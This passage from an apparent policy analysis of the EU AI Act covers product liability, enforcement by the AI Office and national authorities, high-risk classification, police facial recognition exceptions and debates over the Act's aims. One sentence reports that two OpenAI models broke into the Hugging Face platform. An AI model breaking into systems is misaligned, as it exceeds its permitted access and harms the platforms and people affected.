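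The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for damage caused by their defective products even if they were not careless. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements. The documents that providers must keep under the AI Act could therefore help an injured person win a case.

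The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that is never used for professional purposes. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves entitle anyone to compensation under it.

| Harm | Most likely route to compensation |
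|---|---|
| Faulty AI in an insulin pump injures a patient | Product Liability Directive, against the manufacturer |
| A hiring tool discriminates against an applicant | Equality law, against the employer |
| A company unlawfully uses personal data to score someone | GDPR, against the company |
| A scoring error costs a borrower a cheaper loan, with no breach of equality or data protection law | National contract or fault-based law, if any applies |

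The withdrawn directive would have helped most in the last case, and in claims against a provider with which the person has no contract. People harmed by AI still have remedies in the EU, but their chances depend on the kind of harm, and the law is most generous to those who have been physically injured. The expert group asked for redress without distinguishing between kinds of harm.

### The authorities and their first steps

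The Act divides supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, which alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The 2026 amendment extended the Office's powers to most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and to AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office would supervise OpenAI if it sold a hiring tool based on its own model, but a national authority would supervise a start-up that built the tool on OpenAI's model. A rejected applicant would have to find out who made the model before knowing where to complain.

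Member states had to name their national authorities by August 2025, but 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that only eight had notified the Commission of their central contact points by March 2026. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor, so Danes had no national route for complaints. Brinsa's *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (2026) found that several countries still had no designated authority on the Commission's list of 7 September. The delay to the high-risk rules gives these countries more time, but they already need authorities to enforce the bans and disclosure duties.

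The AI Office gained its full powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require companies to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers where these are not enough. The dialogues can solve problems quickly, but they are private, so the public cannot judge what a company promised.

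The AI Office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirming that this was the first use of the new powers. More than thirty companies received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests concerned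 the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went mainly to companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

The requests followed security incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so Benifei's complaint may be about timing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

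*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described critics' complaints in October about the slow pace and the resources of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups called on EU leaders to support full enforcement. These publicly reported steps are questions and warnings, not fines. They concern the makers of models, who answer to the Commission, and not yet the providers of hiring or credit software.

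The EU can also act against AI companies under laws other than the AI Act. The Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images made with the chatbot Grok appeared on the social network X, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A similar case today could also breach the AI Act's new ban on such images, and the AI Office could fine the provider at the 7 percent level.

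## How the setting changes what each principle requires

The Act attaches most of its duties to listed uses, so the same software can be subject to heavy duties in one setting and almost none in another. The expert group wanted all seven requirements to apply to every AI system, with the context determining how much each one required. Golpayegani and colleagues also found this difference in their theme study, with the Act and later EU documents concentrating on particular uses with significant risk.

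Because the AI Act lists high-risk uses, a use that the legislators left out carries almost no duties, even if it turns out to be harmful. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas it already covers, such as employment and policing. When adding a use, the Commission must consider, among other things, whether the people affected can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them and how easily the harm can be reversed.

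### Four settings compared

The table covers only the Act. "Voluntary" refers to the codes of conduct under Article 95. Data protection law also applies, usually the GDPR but Directive (EU) 2016/680 when the police process personal data to fight crime. The high-risk duties begin in December 2027, but the ban on live facial recognition already applies.

| Setting | Transparency | Privacy | Fairness | Accountability |
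|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot | Duty: tell customers it is AI | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, apart from penalties for a missing notice |
| A CV-screening tool | Duty: documentation, instructions, notice, explanation | Narrow duty: document the origin of personal data | Duty: check the data for bias | Duty: conformity assessment, monitoring, incident reports |
| Live facial recognition by police | Duty towards authorities; no guaranteed notice to the people scanned | Ban with exceptions | Duty: check the data for bias | Duty: prior authorisation, notification of each use |
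| A large language model offered to other firms | Duty: information for authorities and customers, public summary | Not at all | Not at all for most models; duty to assess large-scale risks for the most powerful | Duty: answer to the AI Office |

The shop owes its customers little more than the notice. If it let the chatbot judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the full set of high-risk requirements would apply even though the underlying model is the same, because assessing creditworthiness is a listed use.

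The Act comes closest to the Guidelines in its treatment of the CV-screening tool, where all four principles appear as duties. But some applicants may wait a long time to benefit. According to Recital 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, the exemption for older systems covers a whole type and model. A provider that sells the tool to one private employer in November 2027 could therefore sell copies to others in 2029 without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't change the design.

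A language model has no single setting, so its duties depend on its capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters:

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion tokens = 9 × 10²⁴

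6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁵

With the larger training set, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. Widespread discrimination might count, but a bias that affects a few hundred applicants at one firm probably would not. The firm that turns the model into a hiring tool becomes responsible for that bias. The "not at all" under privacy is there because Article 95 covers AI systems, not models, and the chapter on models has no privacy rule.

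The Act is in one respect stricter than the Guidelines on live facial recognition. The expert group asked for clear rules on when AI may identify people automatically and for a distinction between targeted and mass surveillance, but its Guidelines did not call for a ban.

### How a provider can declare a listed use not high-risk

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk requirements. Under Article 6(3), the provider may conclude that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights if the system meets at least one of four conditions. Recital 53 gives examples of these conditions.

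- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves work that a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the wording.
- It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, and does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

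A provider can never use this exception for a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants does this, but one that only converts CVs into a common layout probably does not. The layout tool can still do harm if it drops foreign qualifications it does not recognise, because the employer may then reject good candidates without knowing why. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights warned of this kind of problem in *Assessing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and asked for a narrow reading of the exception.

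No authority has to approve the provider's conclusion. The provider must write down its assessment before it sells the system, give it to an authority on request, and register itself and the system in the EU database. The legislators kept this registration because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but the EU's amendment shortens the required entry.

| Still in the entry | Removed in 2026 |
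|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details | Summary of the reasons for the conclusion |
| System's name and intended purpose | Member states where the system is available |
| Condition the provider relies on | |
| Whether the system is on the market | |

A journalist will be able to see that a provider claims its system does only preparatory work, but not the provider's reasons for that claim. An authority can still ask for the full reasoning. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to comply, and it can fine the provider if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

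Much depends on how strictly authorities read the four conditions. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), they were still a draft when the amendment appeared in July.

### The conditions for live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted or missing people, with no significant delay. The Act bans its use for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces unless the police meet all of these conditions:

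1. **National law.** The member state has passed a law that permits such use. It can also set stricter rules or keep the ban without exceptions.
2. **Purpose.** The police are looking for a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism; or locating a suspect. The suspected crime must be one of 16 kinds listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.
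3. **Target.** They use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person, within limits on time, place and the people covered.
4. **Preparation.** They have assessed the effects on fundamental rights and registered the system. In an urgent case, they can register it afterwards.
5. **Authorisation.** A court or an independent authority has approved the particular use. In an urgent case, the police can start first but must ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete the data and results.
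6. **Notification.** They inform the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. The Commission then publishes yearly totals.

The police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. This matters because most alerts can be false. If cameras scan 50,000 people for one suspect and the system wrongly flags one person in 1,000, it produces about 50 false alerts. Even if it finds the suspect, only about one alert in 51 is correct. For remote identification systems, the Act therefore generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this check for police, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

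The rules are looser when the police search recorded footage. Under Article 26, they can request authorisation up to 48 hours after starting a targeted search for a suspect. They need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from verifiable facts linked to the offence. Every search must be linked to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These rules do not apply until December 2027, but data protection law already allows the use of biometric data only when strictly necessary.

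The line between live and later recognition therefore matters. In guidance from February 2025, the Commission suggested that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Location matters too, because recital 19 excludes border control areas from "publicly accessible spaces", so the ban does not cover travellers in a passport queue.

### Exceptions to notice and public registration

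The four disclosure duties in Article 50 all have exceptions for fighting crime. The exceptions for chatbots and for systems that analyse people's bodies or emotions require safeguards for other people's rights, but those for marking synthetic content and labelling deepfakes do not mention such safeguards. A chatbot that the public can use to report crimes must still disclose that it is AI.

For high-risk systems used by the police, the Act replaces the deployer's usual notice with the rules in Directive 2016/680. Under those rules, national law can let the police delay, restrict or omit information if disclosure would obstruct an investigation. EU or national law can also make exceptions to the right to an explanation in Article 86. Someone profiled by the police may therefore learn less than a job applicant, even though they risk losing their freedom.

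Only the Commission and the responsible national authorities can read the EU database's closed section for police and migration systems, and its entries are shorter than the public ones. Under Article 49 in Osborne Clarke's text, they omit the description of a system's data and operating logic, and the summaries of the deployer's impact assessments. If the provider has declared the system not high-risk, the entry does not state which of the four conditions the provider relied on, so even an official with access must ask for the provider's assessment to find out.

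### What Article 78 keeps confidential

Article 78 requires authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect companies' trade secrets and source code, as well as inspections, court proceedings, classified information and security interests. Providers must still give authorities the documents that the Act requires. Authorities may ask only for what they strictly need and must delete the data when they no longer need it.

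The protection has limits. Article 78 refers to exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, which protect journalism and public-interest disclosures of wrongdoing. The 2026 amendment also requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on the AI systems it supervises, including the company's name and any penalty.

Police and migration authorities have further protection for information about their AI systems. If disclosing confidential information about these systems would endanger security, an authority that received it from another authority must first consult that authority and the deployer. If the police develop a system themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises. The supervisor can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read the documentation. The supervisor therefore needs technical experts with that clearance.

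### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the whole Act, including its bans, if someone sells or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies whether the user is an intelligence agency or a private contractor.

The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. Under recital 24, a system built for an army comes under the Act if the police later use it to fight crime. Cases are harder when a government describes an operation as national security although it resembles ordinary policing. The Act does not define national security. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that governments cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but that case concerned telecoms companies' duties over telephone and internet data, and the Act's exclusion is worded more broadly.

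In recital 24 of the AI Act, the legislators gave two reasons for excluding military, defence and national security uses: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is better suited to governing the use of lethal force. Neither reason makes these uses less dangerous. The Guidelines contain no such exclusion, and the expert group named autonomous weapons as a serious concern.

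### The argument about state power

Civil liberties groups object to these exceptions as a whole. In 2024, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which includes EDRi and Access Now, argued that the Act creates a separate and weaker regime for police, migration and security authorities. The monitoring group Statewatch made a related case in *Automating Authority* (2025). Their argument has four premises:

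1. The state can do things to people that companies cannot, such as arrest, detain or deport them.
2. The more power an organisation has over people, the more they need to know about its decisions and be able to contest them.
3. The Act gives people less information and protection when police, migration or security authorities use AI than when companies do.
4. Other forms of supervision do not make up for this.

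If all four are true, safeguards are weakest where the state's power is greatest.

The legislators largely accepted the first two premises. Recital 59 describes a "significant degree of power imbalance" in policing and warns that opaque AI can undermine the right to a defence. The third premise is right about public information and about national security, where the Act provides no safeguards. It is less accurate about the police, who need permission from a court or an independent authority to use live facial recognition, whereas an employer needs no permission to screen CVs with AI.

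The governments dispute the fourth premise. When the Council announced the political agreement on the Act in December 2023, it said the changes for law enforcement were needed to keep sensitive operational data confidential and to preserve the police's ability to use AI. A suspect who learns that the police are searching for his face can cover it or leave the country. The journalists' group Investigate Europe reported in January 2025, based on records of the negotiations, that France had led the governments pressing for the security exceptions.

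Systems that are kept secret from the public can still be supervised. Article 74(8) of the Act requires member states to have a data protection authority, or an equally independent body, supervise police and migration systems. If the police deny someone access to their own data, Directive 2016/680 lets that person ask the data protection authority to check whether the processing is lawful. Human rights courts can also review uses that the Act excludes.

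This reply justifies secrecy about a current investigation better than secrecy about a system's existence. Publishing the name and purpose of a force's facial recognition software would tell a suspect little about whether officers are looking for him. The Act already combines confidentiality with yearly public totals for live facial recognition, so the EU database could do something similar.

Courts can also help only if someone brings a case, which is hard for people who do not know the police used AI. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a peaceful protester whom the Moscow police had apparently traced with facial recognition. Russian law did not require the police to record such use, so the judges had to infer it from the circumstances. The EU's rules on logs and police files should make such use easier to prove, provided that a court or supervisor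 can see the logs and files.

Hungary soon tested the fourth premise. In March 2025, its parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and the police to identify participants by facial recognition. The maximum fine was 200,000 forints, about €500. Attending a march is not one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, so live recognition for this purpose would breach the Act. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and other groups argued that the Hungarian system could work fast enough to count as live. But if the police compared the images later, the Act's ban on live recognition would not apply, and its rules on searching recorded footage were not yet in force.

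More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June despite a police ban, and the police later announced that they would not fine the participants. The case does not prove that Hungary used live recognition, but it supports the critics on a narrower point. A government could threaten to identify peaceful marchers, while the Act's protection depended on how quickly the police processed their photographs.

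## What the emphasis says about the EU's priorities

The Act gives providers detailed duties to keep records, check data and assess their systems, but it gives affected people few rights and makes wide exceptions for the state. To explain this emphasis, some lawyers and policy researchers describe the Act as a product safety law for the single market, some as a way to turn ethical principles into enforceable duties, and others as an attempt to win enough public trust for people to adopt AI. All three explanations can be partly right, since a law can have several aims, but their differences matter most where those aims conflict and legislators had to choose.

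### A product safety law for the single market

The case for calling the Act market law has four premises:

1. The EU adopted most of the Act under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws so that the single market works.
2. The main requirements apply before a provider sells a high-risk system.
3. Providers mostly judge their own compliance, with technical standards as their guide.
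4. Such a law gives priority to safe products that companies can sell in every member state, and protects individuals mainly by improving the products.

Evers (2024), in *Talking Past Each Other?*, accordingly calls the Commission's proposal "a market entry regulation".

The first premise is nearly correct. In its committee report, the European Parliament (2023) gave Articles 16 and 114 as the Act's legal bases. Article 16 concerns personal data, and recital 3 of the Act limits its role to certain police uses of AI, such as remote biometric identification. The rest of the Act is based on Article 114, the only article that the European Parliament and Council name as a basis for the 2026 amendment.

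But the legal basis is weaker evidence of priorities than it seems. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights. Article 19 allows laws against discrimination, but only if all the member governments agree. Legislators whose only concern was unfair hiring software might therefore still have chosen Article 114. In a 2000 case on tobacco advertising, the Court of Justice held that a law under this article must genuinely improve the internal market, but that protecting health can be a decisive factor in what the law requires.

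The choice of Article 114 affects individuals, because a country generally cannot add its own restrictions on matters that the Act harmonises unless the Act allows it. For example, the Act would probably prevent a government from requiring an independent body to test all credit-scoring software before sale. Countries may, however, keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, an exception that the European Parliament had proposed in its amendments of June 2023.

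The second and third premises are well supported, and the rules on risk management provide further evidence. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note for the governments' negotiators, contains a clause that also appears in the final Article 9. Under this clause, a provider has to deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. Suppose an employer uses a fair hiring tool only on applicants from one neighbourhood. The provider can warn against this in the instructions, but the unfairness comes from the employer's policy, which a law about products does not easily reach.

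The fourth premise doesn't follow from the other three. They show how the Act works, but legislators can use product safety methods to protect something other than safety.

### Ethics turned into enforceable duties

On the second view, the expert group based its requirements on fundamental rights but could not enforce them, and the legislators then added the duties, authorities and fines. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote that Parliament's 2023 amendments "firmly center on universal ethical principles and human rights as ultimate benchmarks".

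The best evidence for this view is the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. It includes software that sorts job applications or marks exams, which a law meant only to protect physical safety would have no reason to cover. The negotiations also show legislators putting rights ahead of business costs. An earlier draft exempted very small companies from some of the rules on credit scoring and on life and health insurance. The Council's presidency proposed dropping the exemptions, because the effect on people's rights "would not depend on the size of the company".

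The final compromise protected individuals less than Parliament had wanted. Parliament wanted people to be able to go to court if a supervisory authority ignored their complaint, but Article 85 contains no such right. It also wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but the Act makes exceptions for the police.

According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the negotiators also narrowed the fundamental rights impact assessment to public bodies and a few kinds of company, "letting the overwhelming majority of private actors off the hook". They removed a proposal that deployers involve representatives of the people affected.

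The legislators turned parts of the Guidelines into duties, especially on data and documentation, but were much less willing to give individuals rights they could enforce themselves.

### Trust for the sake of adoption

The third view is economic. AI will bring its benefits only if people use it, and they will not use it unless they trust it. Safeguards make AI more trustworthy and show people that it is, so safeguards should increase its use.

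EU officials have openly argued since before the Act that trustworthy AI would help Europe compete. The expert group wrote in the Guidelines that it would enable "responsible competitiveness". AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) reports that in June 2019 Mariya Gabriel, then the commissioner for the digital economy, described the goal as technology that "respects privacy, provides transparency and prevents discrimination", and that she linked this to competitive strength. The Commission's 2020 White Paper called a lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI".

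The market motive was also there from the start. Smuha explains that Denmark, Finland, Germany and other countries were already working on their own AI ethics, which risked confusing companies that wanted to operate across a single European market. An ethical framework for the whole EU would help them. The difference between the Guidelines and the Act is therefore not simply one of ethics versus commerce.

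Under Article 1, the Act aims to improve the internal market, support innovation, lead more people to use "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and give strong protection to health, safety and fundamental rights. But *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust itself. The legislators assumed that trust would follow from trustworthy products.

Some of the Act's duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, may reduce trust. Altay and Gilardi found in experiments that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true. Requiring labels makes more sense if the legislators wanted people to trust AI only when it is trustworthy than if they wanted only to make people comfortable with it.

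### The general principles that Parliament proposed

A 2023 proposal provides a test of these explanations. On 14 June, Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position contained a new Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems", which is unrelated to the Article 4a on sensitive data that the 2026 amendment added.

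The 2023 proposal would have required every company or body covered by the Act to make its "best efforts" to follow six principles: human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, and the well-being of society and the environment. These match the expert group's requirements, except that accountability is missing. The omission is surprising because Parliament wanted stronger remedies than the final Act provides. Parliament may have thought the rest of the law dealt with accountability, but the article does not explain the choice.

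The proposal was also weaker than its title suggests. For high-risk systems, providers and deployers would have complied with the principles by meeting the Act's ordinary requirements. For other AI, they could have applied the principles through disclosure duties, standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations". A shop using a chatbot would have had to try to be fair, but it is unclear what an authority could have penalised it for.

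| Parliament's proposal | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Six principles, each with a definition | Almost the same definitions in recital 27, plus accountability without one |
| All operators must make their best efforts | Recital 27 asks for the principles to guide design "when possible" |
| The Commission must include the principles in its requests for standards, and standards bodies must treat them as objectives | Recital 27 encourages standards bodies to take them into account |
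| A purpose clause on uptake and protection | Article 1, with the internal market added |

Recital 27 defines every requirement except accountability, probably because of how it was drafted. The negotiators seem to have taken the definitions from Parliament's article, which had none for accountability, and then added accountability without defining it. The missing definition is therefore poor evidence that they considered accountability less important. The recital's narrow wording on fairness, which covers only biases that the law already prohibits, also came from Parliament, which had asked for the most protection.

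The EU appears to have published no official reason for moving the principles to a recital. In the version it adopted in March 2024, the European Parliament (2024) notes only that the new text replaces its earlier amendments. One plausible reason is that an article stating what companies "shall" do without creating new obligations would have confused companies and courts. Another is that the governments did not want even a soft duty for low-risk AI. That reluctance would fit a law that ties duties to risk.

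The move took away fewer enforceable rights than the phrase "all AI systems" suggests. The more serious loss was Parliament's requirement that those drafting standards aim for fairness and transparency, because providers will mostly follow the standards in practice. That requirement might have made it harder to propose a standard that defines bias as whatever providers and deployers do not want.

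The AI Act kept the purpose clause in a binding article but not the principles, which gives some support to the view that the EU's first priority was the uptake of AI. But the same clause names fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. In September 2023 the Council's presidency asked the member governments whether they could be "flexible" about mentioning democracy and the rule of law, so these words were a concession for some governments.

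### The charge of ethics washing

If trust helps to sell AI, companies have a reason to engage in "ethics washing", which means using talk about ethics to look responsible while changing little. Some of the strongest accusations of ethics washing against the Guidelines came from inside the expert group.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, wanted the Guidelines to include "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should allow. Shortly before the Guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) reported in slides for an event at the European Parliament that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". *AlgorithmWatch's No red lines*, which draws on interviews with Metzinger and other members, blames industry for weakening the text. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, supports Metzinger's further claim that industry encourages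 debates about ethics to delay regulation.

In the article that became the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the Guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best document in the world on the subject. He dismissed "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. This objection is weaker against the Guidelines than against the slogan, because the expert group also applied "trustworthy" to the people and organisations behind a system.

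Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, had helped to lead the work on the assessment list. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), by contrast, she called the result "a breakthrough" because such a diverse group had produced it. A critic would see her role as confirming how much influence industry had, while a defender would see companies helping to write questions they would later have to answer.

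The accusation is well founded as a description of the text, since the Guidelines list "critical concerns" instead of prohibitions. The claim that they would delay regulation has held up less well. The Commission proposed a binding law two years after the Guidelines, partly because the expert group had pointed out gaps in existing law. The proposal included a ban on social scoring by public authorities. Nobody can know whether a law would have come sooner without the Guidelines.

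In 2020, two ethicists from the Commission's expert group wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts when it wrote the White Paper.

### Whether acceptable risk makes AI trustworthy

Even a binding law can promise more trust than it earns. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Commission confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Their argument has four steps:

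1. The Commission wanted to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness" for high-risk systems and required a conformity assessment for this purpose.
2. To comply, the provider must reduce the risks until those that remain are acceptable.
3. A system therefore counts as trustworthy once experts, usually the provider's own, judge its risks acceptable.
4. What is acceptable depends on values as well as facts, and the people who bear a risk may disagree with the experts.

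Suppose a provider finds that its software wrongly rejects 2 percent of creditworthy applicants and considers this acceptable. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show whether 2 percent is too many or whether the applicants should have had a say.

Laux and colleagues also distinguish trust from trustworthiness. People can trust a bad system blindly, or distrust a good one. Members of a group that has suffered discrimination may have sound reasons to doubt an official assurance that satisfies others. In their view, an organisation earns trustworthiness over time, through controls, communication and accountability, so nobody can establish it before the system goes on sale.

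Research on public attitudes finds that people who trust regulators also tend to accept a technology's risks, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust in regulators makes people accept the risks, the Act will increase the use of AI only where people already trust the Act and its authorities. If people instead trust AI because they find its risks acceptable, AI's actual results will affect their trust more than certification will.

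Laux and colleagues found the language of acceptability in the Guidelines too, where the expert group wrote of preventing "unacceptable harm" and of trade-offs that are not ethically acceptable. This way of thinking was therefore present before lawyers took over from ethicists, although the Commission's White Paper did not use the notion. The expert group also wanted to involve the people affected, but the legislators made that voluntary.

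The paper concerns AI in public institutions and the Commission's 2021 proposal, and parts of it are now out of date. The final Act added a complaint procedure, a right to an explanation and impact assessments. The paper's claim that the Act treats trustworthiness as a fixed label is also too strong, because even the proposal required providers to monitor their systems after sale. But the Act still has the central problem, since under Article 9 the provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

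*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (2024) gives a more favourable account, describing the Act as infrastructure for trust. High-risk systems carry the CE mark, the same sign of conformity found on toys and kettles. People rarely check a kettle's wiring before using it, because the mark and the authorities behind it make it reasonable to rely on the kettle. The Act could make it reasonable to rely on AI in the same way.

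Comparing the CE mark on credit-scoring software to the one on a kettle works for the bank that buys the software, but less well for the loan applicant, who did not choose the product and may never see the mark. People can also usually tell when a kettle is faulty, whereas an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects may think the decision was fair. The less people can notice a fault themselves, the more their trust has to depend on outside checks, and the Act does not require an outside check before such software goes on sale.

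### What companies and officials meant by the same words

Evers compared how the Commission, Google and Microsoft wrote about ethical AI between 2017 and June 2023, concentrating on transparency and fairness. Evers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how writers define terms, which arguments they use and whose interests those arguments serve. The analysis distinguished agreement on words from agreement on what those words mean.

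Google had no separate transparency principle but discussed transparency under other headings. Microsoft wanted people to understand how AI systems behave but did not specify how to achieve this. The EU's voluntary Guidelines and both companies treated fairness mainly as technical bias that engineers could reduce. The Guidelines also mentioned unfair competition and price collusion, and asked for openness about business models, but the companies did not address these issues.

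The disagreements came into the open once the Commission proposed a law.

| Principle | The Commission's 2021 proposal | The companies' objections | The final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Authorities get full access to data sets and, if necessary, source code | Risks to security, personal data and trade secrets | Access remains, with conditions and confidentiality |
| Fairness | Data must be "free of errors and complete" | Technically impossible; rules should target results | Data must be so "to the best extent possible" |

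Google argued that handing over data sets could expose personal information that it would otherwise have deleted. Microsoft wanted the law to test whether a system provides "a similar quality of service" to different groups, instead of prescribing the quality of its data. Evers interprets this as an attempt to keep control over how to comply.

Microsoft may have had a selfish motive, but it was right that no provider can guarantee data without errors. Its point about results also resembles Meding's criticism that Article 10 covers a system's data and not its decisions. The softer wording in the final Act is therefore not clear evidence that the legislators gave in to industry.

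Evers also finds that the Commission's idea of fairness narrowed from human bias and institutions in the Guidelines to data quality in the proposal. But Evers attributes the Guidelines to the Commission, and an independent group wrote them, so some of the apparent change may be a difference between two sets of authors. The study covers only two companies, one researcher interpreted all the texts, and Evers acknowledges that the study cannot prove the proposed law caused the companies to change their language.

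The finding still matters for surveys that count principles, because agreement on a principle is weak evidence of a shared priority until someone has to give something up to follow it. Google, Microsoft and the Commission could all support "transparency" as long as nobody had to decide whether an inspector may read the source code.

### What the delay of 2026 reveals

The 2026 amendment kept the August 2026 date for the disclosure duties but delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 and August 2028. This may be because the standards and authorities were not ready, or because the EU now gives more weight to competitiveness and less to protection.

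According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislators' official reason is that late standards and late national authorities made compliance more expensive than expected. This fits the different treatment of the two sets of duties, since a provider can put a notice on a chatbot without a harmonised standard but needs to know what "sufficiently representative" means before it can certify a hiring tool. The legislators did allow four more months where disclosure was technically harder, as with marking content from existing generators.

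The explanation has weaknesses. Caroli's *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* points out that standards are voluntary, so the high-risk rules could legally have applied without them. The Act does need authorities to enforce it, and Caroli considers the member states' delays in setting them up the more important factor. But national authorities also enforce most of the disclosure duties, which started on time. The delays alone therefore cannot explain why only the high-risk rules were postponed, although inspecting a hiring tool takes much more expertise than checking for a notice.

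The other changes in the amendment help to separate the two explanations.

| Change | Do late standards or authorities explain it? |
|---|---|
| Later start for the high-risk rules | Yes, at least partly |
| Less information in the public database | No |
| Weaker duty on staff AI literacy | No |
| Separate treatment of AI in machinery | No; the stated reason is overlapping rules |
| New ban on intimate images and child abuse material | No, and it adds to companies' duties |

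The change for machinery was among the most disputed. Legislators moved the EU's machinery regulation to a part of Annex I where the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

A coalition including AlgorithmWatch, EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty International sees the whole amendment as deregulation "under the banner of 'simplification'". In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, they object that the Commission reopened the law before its main safeguards applied and without a proper impact assessment. They fear that powerful companies will learn to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. They also warn that machinery rules, written for physical safety, may not address how AI sets workers' pace or monitors them. That risk is real but limited, because systems intended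 to monitor workers' performance should still count as high-risk under Annex III.

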